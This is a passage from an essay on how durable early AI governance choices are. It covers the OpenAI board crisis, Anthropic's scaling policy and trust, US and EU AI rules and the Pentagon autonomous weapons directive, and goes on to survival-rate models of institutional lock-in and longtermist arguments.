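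On Friday 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

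The board mostly kept its reasons for firing Altman to itself. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Employees heard almost none of this in November 2023, so they had little reason to take the board's side.

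They also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take him back. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman to return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

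On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a job for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to quit believable. An employee who quits alone gives up salary and shares and barely affects the company. Employees with a guaranteed job at Microsoft had much less to lose by quitting, and each new signature made it more likely that the work would move there too. The board reportedly asked Dario Amodei whether he would merge Anthropic with OpenAI and run both, but he declined.

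Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. The investigating law firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He then rejoined the board.

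No court overruled OpenAI's directors, and nobody changed the rule that let them dismiss Sam Altman. They could have refused to resign, but they would then have governed a company with few staff. Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and would have employed the people who knew how to develop it, so the board could not have stopped the work even if it had been willing to let OpenAI collapse.

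A board of this kind might still be able to remove a founder in other circumstances. This one gave no convincing explanation, had no allies among the senior staff and had not lined up a successor whom employees would accept. If it had published Sutskever's evidence on the first day, some of the 700 might have hesitated, but it is hard to say whether enough would have, given the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

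### The 2025 reorganisation and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could challenge it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The reorganisation that October gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26% and the right to appoint the directors. It also removed the caps on investors' returns.

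An example with invented numbers shows what the Foundation gained and lost. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, they could take all of it and the Foundation would get nothing, while a 26% stake would give it $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would get $9 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The Foundation would get the same amount either way if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion. It therefore gave up the most if AI produces enormous wealth, which is the case the founders had designed the caps for.

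Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the original charity. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict. A claim was in time only if the harm occurred after a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim.

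The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether Microsoft had helped to break one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that there was no binding agreement to remain purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI needed more money than a charity could raise, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought the evidence was so strong that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

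Time limits on lawsuits can make a departure from a founding promise permanent. Anyone who wants to defend the promise has to notice the departure, have the right to sue, and do so within a few years. Elon Musk had the right to bring his case against OpenAI to trial, but he sued too late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the verdict removed the most prominent legal threat to OpenAI's new structure.

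### Two safety pledges

In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the defence department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June Sundar Pichai published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google dropped those exclusions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Competition for government work probably helped cause the reversal, which a change of leader can't explain because Pichai still ran the company. Staff had also lost some of their power over management, which had dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract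 with the Israeli government.

Employees helped create a limit at Google in 2018 and helped defeat a board's decision at OpenAI in 2023. They can strengthen or weaken a rule, depending on what they want.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the company's safeguards to what its models could do. Anthropic promised to pause training or withhold a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Parts of the policy took effect. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep the model from being stolen or helping people make biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them.

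Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause, which had lasted two years and five months. Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A company with a short lead delays the technology very little by pausing alone, which is an argument for the change, but this was also true in 2023. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and a company that drops the promise once competition gets fierce gives outsiders little reason to rely on its other promises. Still, in August 2026, six months after withdrawing the general commitment, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for a few weeks, although its policy did not require it to.

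### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a better record so far, partly because Anthropic built it into the company's ownership. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the design. Morley is a law professor at Yale, and all three advised Anthropic on the trust, so they are well informed but not neutral. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, and its trustees choose their successors. Legally it is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. The company and groups of its long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust in court, but the public can't.

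Anthropic phased in the trust's power over the board and promised that the trust would choose a majority of directors within four years. It also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and made the required majority grow as the trust gained power. The reasoning was that mistakes would be most likely at the start and the stakes highest later. This is a sensible way to entrench a rule that nobody has tried before.

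Anthropic kept its promise to let its trust appoint a majority of the company's board. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The membership of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has changed faster than its rules. Two of the five original trustees left within eight months: Jason Matheny, to avoid conflicts of interest, and Paul Christiano, to join the new American AI Safety Institute. Their replacements include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom the trust appointed in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Because trustees pick their successors, they can change what the trust stands for without changing its rules.

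Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic also created the founders' Class F share, which gave the founders power alongside the trust. The trustees have never publicly dismissed a director or opposed Amodei on a major decision. OpenAI's board also looked secure until it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, after which he was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him left.

### Executive orders, institutes and chips

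President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither president needed anyone else's consent to act.

Some effects of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted after Trump revoked it. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the guidance issued under the order for federal agencies but kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer. Keeping that requirement took little effort and gave the new administration people who could carry out its own plans.

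Something similar happened to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in early November 2023 to test advanced models. Both countries had new governments by the end of January 2025, and each government kept its team of technical experts but redirected them towards its own priorities. In February British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned his into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither body could force a company to hand over a model, so developers had little reason to campaign to abolish either one.

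American controls on chip exports have lasted longer. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover them. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have limited sales to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap that rule.

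The restrictions on China then loosened. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The licence requirement remained, but officials used it to allow sales of a chip that the earlier rules had kept out of China.

The controls rest on a 2018 statute, which gives them an existing office, a licensing procedure and penalties. Politicians in both parties also want to slow China's military progress. Biden's order had neither advantage to the same degree. Both were executive decisions, so legal form can't explain why the order ended after fifteen months while the controls have lasted more than four years.

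### The European Union's AI Act

The EU took more than three years to turn the European Commission's proposal into the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act applies in stages. A few bans, including one on governments scoring citizens' behaviour, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The largest set of duties, which covers "high-risk" uses such as AI that screens job applicants, was due to take effect in August 2026.

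The technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and many businesses lobbied for a delay. The Commission proposed one in November 2025. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026.

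The vetoes that slow down EU legislation protected the Act less than they might have, because Parliament and the member states both wanted the delay and agreed on it in only about eight months. But if they had not agreed by August, the original duties would have applied, whereas a president can revoke an executive order without having to meet such a deadline.

Lawmakers can also weaken a statute without repealing any of it, by delaying when its duties take effect. A sixteen-month delay frees companies from a duty for that time, and companies that expect another delay may put off preparing for it.

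### The directive on autonomous weapons

The longest-lived AI rule in this group is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It was the first American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed it on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide ban on such weapons.

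Carter's directive permitted autonomous weapons, provided that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also set testing rules to reduce the chance of unintended attacks. Before formal development, and again before the armed forces could use it, an autonomous weapon needed approval from two under secretaries and the country's top military officer. Some categories were exempt from this review, such as weapons that defend a ship or base under human supervision, and the deputy secretary could waive it if there was an urgent military need.

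In January 2023, under a different president, Kathleen Hicks approved a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Arms Control Association found it "remarkably similar" to the first. The new version still didn't define an appropriate level of human judgement. It added the department's ethical principles for AI, clarified which weapons needed senior review, and created a working group to gather information for the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, said the approval requirements hadn't changed, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

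Several features help explain why the directive lasted. It prohibited nothing that the armed forces badly wanted, because weapons that didn't qualify for an exemption could still go to review. Its standard was vague enough for officials under Obama, Trump and Biden to interpret in their own ways. The review also gave a say to the senior officials who could have abolished it, much as presidents gain from their sole authority over nuclear weapons.

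A less flattering explanation is that the rule was seldom tested. For most of the decade, few weapons came close to needing approval. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without a record of rejected or altered designs, outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything. The directive has lasted fourteen years, which is good evidence that officials found it acceptable but not that it restrained them.

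The directive's first serious test came in 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). A week later, in a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned about a revision that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

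Officials had reopened the directive for a full revision only once, so opponents had few opportunities to change it. An annual review removes that advantage. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for clearer definitions within the existing framework, partly because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Clearer terms would make the rule easier to enforce, but they would also leave each administration less room to interpret it, which might make the next one more eager to replace it.

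Military practice can change even if the directive does not. In April 2026 the military approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The change became public only when Bloomberg reported it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement is stricter than anything in the directive, but it is not binding.

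Some senators want to put limits on military AI into law. On 10 June the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill with a framework that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It also urges the defence department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Such a law would be harder for a later defence secretary to undo, but it would protect the expansion of military AI as well as the limits on it.

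### How long each kind of rule lasted

In the table, a rule ended when its makers or their successors withdrew its central promise. A plus sign means the rule was still in force on 1 December 2026.

| Rule or body | Made | Who decided | What they promised | First major change | Years lasted | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a pure nonprofit | Dec 2015 | Founders | No need to earn a return | 2019: for-profit subsidiary | 3.3 | Cost of training |
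| OpenAI's capped profits | Mar 2019 | OpenAI's board | Nonprofit gets all profit above the caps | 2025: caps abolished | 6.6 | Investors' demands |
| OpenAI as a public benefit corporation | Oct 2025 | OpenAI's board, after talks with two attorneys general | Foundation appoints directors | None | 1.1+ | – |
| Google's exclusion of weapons | Jun 2018 | Pichai, under staff pressure | No AI for weapons | 2025: exclusion dropped | 6.7 | Competition, security policy |
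| Anthropic's pause pledge | Sep 2023 | Anthropic's leaders and board | Stop if safeguards fall behind | 2026: pledge dropped | 2.4 | Competition |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sep 2023 | Anthropic's leaders and board | Trust elects most directors | 2026: founders' voting share | 3.2+ | Stock-market listing |
| US executive order | Oct 2023 | Biden | Developers report large training runs | 2025: revoked | 1.2 | New president |
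| UK AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak | Test advanced models | 2025: renamed, security focus | 3.1+ | New government |
| US AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Biden administration | Test advanced models | 2025: renamed, new focus | 3.1+ | New president |
| US chip controls on China | Oct 2022 | Commerce Department | Licences for advanced chips | 2023: tightened | 4.2+ | Chips designed around the limits |
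| EU AI Act | Aug 2024 | European Parliament and member states | Duties according to risk | 2026: high-risk duties postponed | 2.3+ | Missing standards, lobbying |
| Autonomous weapons directive | Nov 2012 | Carter | Human judgement and senior review | 2023: revised | 14.0+ | Ten years of new technology |

The twelve arrangements have been in force for a combined 51 years, and five have ended. That is a rate of about 10% a year, compared with roughly 4% for national constitutions. At 10% a year, an arrangement has about a one in eight chance of lasting 20 years.

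The recorded rate at which institutions ended differs by type. Both voluntary pledges ended, after a combined 9.1 years, a rate of about 22% a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ownership arrangements had two endings in a combined 14.2 years, or 14% a year. The executive acts had one ending in a combined 25.6 years, or 4% a year, though this rises to 9% without the weapons directive. The only statute is still in force after 2.3 years, too short a time to estimate a rate.

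These numbers are weak evidence. With only five endings, the data are compatible with a true overall rate anywhere from about 3% to 23%, and the ranges for the separate types overlap almost completely. Three of the twelve rows concern OpenAI, so they aren't independent. The sample is also hand-picked. Famous reversals attract attention, which makes early AI rules look more fragile than they are, while the directive is included partly because it is old. A complete list of AI policies from 2012 would probably include many that their authors have since forgotten.

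The result also depends on what counts as an ending. Eleven of the twelve have had a major change, most of them within four years. If changes like the EU's postponement or the H200 decision count as the end of the original choice, hardly any of the twelve have lasted.

Only one of the five endings, the revocation of Biden's order, followed a change of office-holder. Pichai led Google both when it adopted its exclusion and when it dropped it. Amodei led Anthropic throughout the life of the pause pledge, and Altman helped to found OpenAI and ran it through both changes of structure. Historically, the threat to a ruler's choices has usually been a successor with other ideas, but at the AI companies the same leaders reversed their own choices as the money and the competition grew.

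The institutions that survived were mostly useful to later decision-makers. New governments could redirect the institutes, use export licences as a bargaining tool and interpret the directive as they liked. The pledges gave the companies a good reputation but became harder to keep each year. A voluntary pledge might last much longer if it stayed easy to keep, and a statute could be repealed quickly if every party came to dislike it.

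### Whether the reversals were the lasting choices

These cases could mean that early choices about AI rarely last, and that today's decision-makers have much less long-run influence than they or their critics think. If so, a bad rule is no cause for panic, because someone will probably rewrite it within a decade.

But some of the reversals may themselves be early choices with lasting effects. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a structure that let it take money from investors, and it used that money to build ChatGPT. That structure is gone, but the company, its investors and the competitors that responded to ChatGPT remain. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times, so choices made inside one small nonprofit influenced who leads two of today's largest AI companies.

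All five endings removed a limit on what companies could do. This is weak evidence of a drift toward looser rules, because nearly every rule in the table was a limit, so almost any ending would have removed one. The smaller changes included both tightening and loosening. Officials tightened the chip controls before loosening them, the EU added bans while postponing duties, and two attorneys general kept OpenAI's business under its nonprofit.

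A better way to choose between the readings is to ask how hard it would be to restore the earlier arrangement. By that test, neither reversal looks especially permanent. Any president could sign Biden's reporting rule again at any time. The government would have missed nearly two years of reports, but it could still receive the next ones. Google could exclude weapons again, though it would lose some contracts and face an argument with the defence department.

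It would be much harder to make OpenAI a pure nonprofit again. In March 2026 alone it raised $122 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, more than 100 times what its original backers had promised in 2015. The new investors would have to give up their shares or be paid more than any charity could afford. The effects of the chip controls in China would also be hard to reverse. The controls gave companies and officials there a strong reason to develop Chinese chips, and the factories and trained engineers would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction.

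## How long an early choice can matter

The AI rules and company structures described above have ended at a rate of about 10% a year. If that rate held, about 1 in 38,000 would last a century.

If an arrangement has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. When h is 1%, 37% of arrangements last a century and about 1 in 20,000 last a thousand years. Half of national constitutions end within 19 years, so if their chance of ending were the same every year, only 2.6% would last a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement would need a yearly chance of ending below about 1 in 1.4 million.

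These figures assume that the hazard is known. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that uncertainty about a constant hazard has the same effect as a hazard that falls over time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new institution is ordinary, with a hazard of 4% a year, and a 10% chance that it is unusually sturdy, with a hazard of 0.01% a year. Its chance of surviving a thousand years is about 9%, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is sturdy. If the hazard were known to be 3.6% a year, the average of the two cases, surviving that long would be practically impossible.

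The average lifetime of past institutions is a poor guide to the very long run. A small chance that AI makes some institutions far more durable than any before them would matter more than a precise estimate of how long constitutions usually last.

### What it takes to last indefinitely

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the chance that an arrangement ends in each successive period, given that it has survived so far. Its chance of lasting for ever is

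S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

Since 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, S can't exceed e to the power of −(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …). S is therefore zero if the hazards add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number, then from some period onwards they add up to less than 0.5. The chance of failing at some point from then on is also less than 0.5, so S is positive as long as failure wasn't certain in any earlier period.

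An institutional arrangement can last for ever only if its hazard, the chance that it ends in a given year after surviving until then, falls fast enough for the sum of the hazards over all years to be finite. If the hazard is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, and the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is about 0.64, and half of all such arrangements last for ever.

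Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a government might lower its yearly risk of failure fast enough to last. The leaders of a world government first secure their position for 10 years, then use those years to secure another 20, use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The table shows the government's chance of surviving if the risk of failure stays at 10% per stage, and if it starts at 10% and halves at each stage.

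| Stages completed | Total time | Risk stays at 10% | Risk halves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 years | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 10,230 years | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10 million years | 12% | 81% |
| 30 | 11 billion years | 4% | 81% |

In the third column, the chance of survival tends to zero over time, while in the fourth, about 81% of such governments survive forever. But even in the third column, a government has a 12% chance of lasting ten million years, which is long enough for almost any purpose. This is more because the stages lengthen than because the risk falls. If every stage lasted only 10 years and carried a 10% risk, about 1 in 38,000 governments would survive a thousand years.

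The important assumption is therefore that a period of security can be used to secure a longer one. MacAskill offers historical examples of rulers who tried to entrench a creed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Pol Pot set out to purify his party and country, and lost power less than four years after taking it. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves, but most of the attempts failed at the first or second stage. Destroying a rival belief seems to have more lasting results than trying to preserve one's own. The most successful example on MacAskill's list is Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which began in 1209. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

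MacAskill thinks a group can probably already reach escape velocity, because AGI may arrive before a group that is secure today loses power. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal values. The founders would have made that outcome more likely, but people born two centuries later, who could have chosen other values, would have settled it.

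A risk that leaders can't reduce would limit how long such a government could last. If an outside event had a one-in-a-million chance of ending it each year, half of all such governments would be gone after about 700,000 years, even if they had dealt with every other risk.

### When the institution lasts but the difference does not

Norway gave women the vote in 1913. Denmark followed in 1915 and Sweden by 1921, so if the Norwegian parliament had refused, a later one would probably have agreed within a few years. The 1913 decision may therefore have made a difference for less than a decade, even though the right it granted has lasted more than a century.

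A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a country with some legal protection has a 1% chance each year of losing it, and a country without it has a 4% chance each year of gaining it. Let D be the gap between the two countries' chances of having the protection. Every year, losses by the first country and gains by the second both shrink the gap:

next year's D = D × (1 − 0.01 − 0.04) = 0.95 × D

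The protection has an even chance of lasting 69 years without a break, but the difference made by adopting it early halves about every 14 years, and only 0.6% remains after a century. Estimating how long an early choice matters therefore means adding the chance of losing what was chosen to the chance that others would have reached it anyway. The effect can also outlast the institution, as with Peru's forced-labour system, which may still affect incomes two centuries after Spain abolished it.

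Different starting points might lead to the same result in the long run, and *AGI and Lock-in* lists several ways this could happen. Human extinction within a million years could be almost certain, competition could push all intelligent life towards whatever spreads fastest, or moral reflection could lead everyone to the same goal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that many different values could be made stable instead, but they accept that someone could reasonably think any of these three outcomes is probable.

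Some argue that if careful thinkers tend to agree, only an institution that refused to investigate some questions could keep values that reflection would have overturned. Early choices would then matter mainly because they would determine whether people remained free to reflect.

MacAskill argues that other civilisations might replace ours even after human extinction, which looks like the clearest case of an effect that can't be undone. He thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, this region would have a 25% chance of staying empty. Someone who expected those civilisations to be as good as a human one would then have to cut their estimate of the long-run value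 of preventing extinction by 75%.

AI takeover raises the same issue, because the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that civilisation would be worse than a human one is predicting the quality of the very distant future. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction and dismiss as guesswork any view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

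### Events that cancel an early effect

Tarsney uses the same reasoning to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future. He compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction with spending it on public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

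His calculation starts a thousand years from now. He cautiously guesses that if everyone worked only on survival until then, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about 20,000 of the total 10¹⁶ hours of work, so it raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

From then on, "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the benefit. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money helped to save, or a new civilisation might arise that would have filled the gap anyway. After either event, what happened a thousand years from now no longer matters. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

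If people never leave Earth and live about as well as today, their civilisation produces about 6 billion QALYs a year. Leaving aside the limit that the ageing sun puts on life here, the expected benefit of the $1 million is

p × 6 billion / r = 0.00012 / r QALYs.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 83 million years. Even Tarsney considers that extremely demanding.

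The threshold is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. In a version of the model where settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports an average of 300 million people, spending the money to prevent extinction does more good if r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts ten times as long can be worth up to ten thousand times as much.

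Institutions would do badly by this standard. A 19-year median implies a hazard of about 3.6% a year, some 270 times the easier threshold. A powerful decision-maker can affect the next decade far more than a donor with $1 million can, but that advantage fades too. At that hazard, even a leader certain to settle a question today would have at most a 1 in 7 quadrillion chance of still affecting it when Tarsney's clock starts. The donor's chance is 1 in 50 trillion, about 140 times better. Tarsney expects r to be higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people can undo such changes more easily or achieve them later.

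Even a small chance of very long persistence can dominate the calculation. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement less than a one in a thousand chance, or to give less than that chance to r being below one in a million if settlement happens. Those two chances alone make reducing extinction risk about 47 times as valuable as public health. But the conclusion depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the money has only a 1 in 50 trillion chance of helping. Tarsney is uneasy about this, and anyone unwilling to bet on such tiny probabilities has a reason to discount the argument.

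His model also assumes that cancelling events are independent of the choice being assessed. That is reasonable for a donation, but a government at escape velocity would use its power to prevent those events. He and MacAskill disagree partly about whether a sufficiently powerful group could lower r.

### Why the flux might end

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into one lasting state, even though it has changed constantly so far. He compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always ends up in one slot. He thinks AI-enforced institutions could stop several of the forces that have driven historical change.

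Individuals might also stop changing. If people could live indefinitely and edit their own minds, a believer could make his faith immune to any future evidence. He might do this under social pressure to prove his loyalty. This would affect the long run mainly if the people who did it held power.

A dictator with no foreign rivals could still hand back power or have a change of heart. But MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against opponents, which a dictator would never have to do.

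A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the essay objected, much as Robin Hanson did, that competition between several such institutions could keep values changing. MacAskill answers that the world could also become stable without a single winner if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because someone eventually invented a way past them. Once there was nothing important left to invent, an advantage to defenders could be permanent.

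Space settlement could make early choices last indefinitely, even if nobody intended it. If a star system is very hard to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold nearly all resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed allocation system could lock in its designers' mistakes. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

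It might also happen soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. In a related example from *AGI and Lock-in*, independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently impossible.

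Nobody can test whether star systems will be easy to defend, and defenders would have to keep their advantage through every later invention. Even if they did, secure ownership wouldn't guarantee that the owners kept the same values. A group could hold the same stars for a billion years and repeatedly change its mind about what to do with them. The argument therefore better supports the claim that an early distribution of power could last than the claim that any particular constitution or creed would.

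### An estimate of one third

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with equal chances. If good counts as 1 and bad as 0, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It falls by a third if, by 2100, the odds have moved to about 79 to 21 in either direction, since 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17. The expected fall would be the same if events this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds even.

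The figure of a third is MacAskill's own judgement, and he shows no calculation for it. When he wrote the essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive growth, and fairly likely that some people will use the resulting technology to control the future. These estimates make a large fall in variance plausible, but they don't show why the figure should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. The figure also depends on how one measures value. If a galaxy full of happy people is worth billions of times as much as a happy Earth, nearly all the variance comes from whether and how people settle the galaxy.

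This is still a strong claim. The expected falls from successive centuries can't add up to more than the whole, so at most three centuries in the entire future could each account for a third.

### Are people alive now specially placed?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity must survive its most dangerous period before it can spread through the galaxy. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues against a stronger version of this claim, that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live.

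He measures influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later. Influence therefore depends on what the person knows. Someone who could change everything without being able to know it would be at a pivotal moment but not an influential one. A real example may be the German customs official whose suggestion helped turn Europe's treaties into something like a constitution.

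His main argument starts from the prior, the probability a claim deserves before considering specific evidence. Without such evidence, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If people settle even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance drops to 1 in a million trillion. Space settlement is what makes early choices look so important, but it also makes it seem unlikely that anyone alive now is making the most important ones.

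Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome this. The Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of around 3, and statisticians treat 100 as decisive.

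MacAskill also finds the conclusion "fishy". He argues that someone who concludes that their own era is the most important should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that it wasn't shuffled properly. His example is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rest of China because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si's claim was more reasonable than the example suggests. The Qin dynasty fell within 15 years of unifying China, but emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

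A separate argument is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and had no idea how long the future might be. If knowledge keeps growing, later people will probably know much better how to help, so it may be wiser to pass resources on to them.

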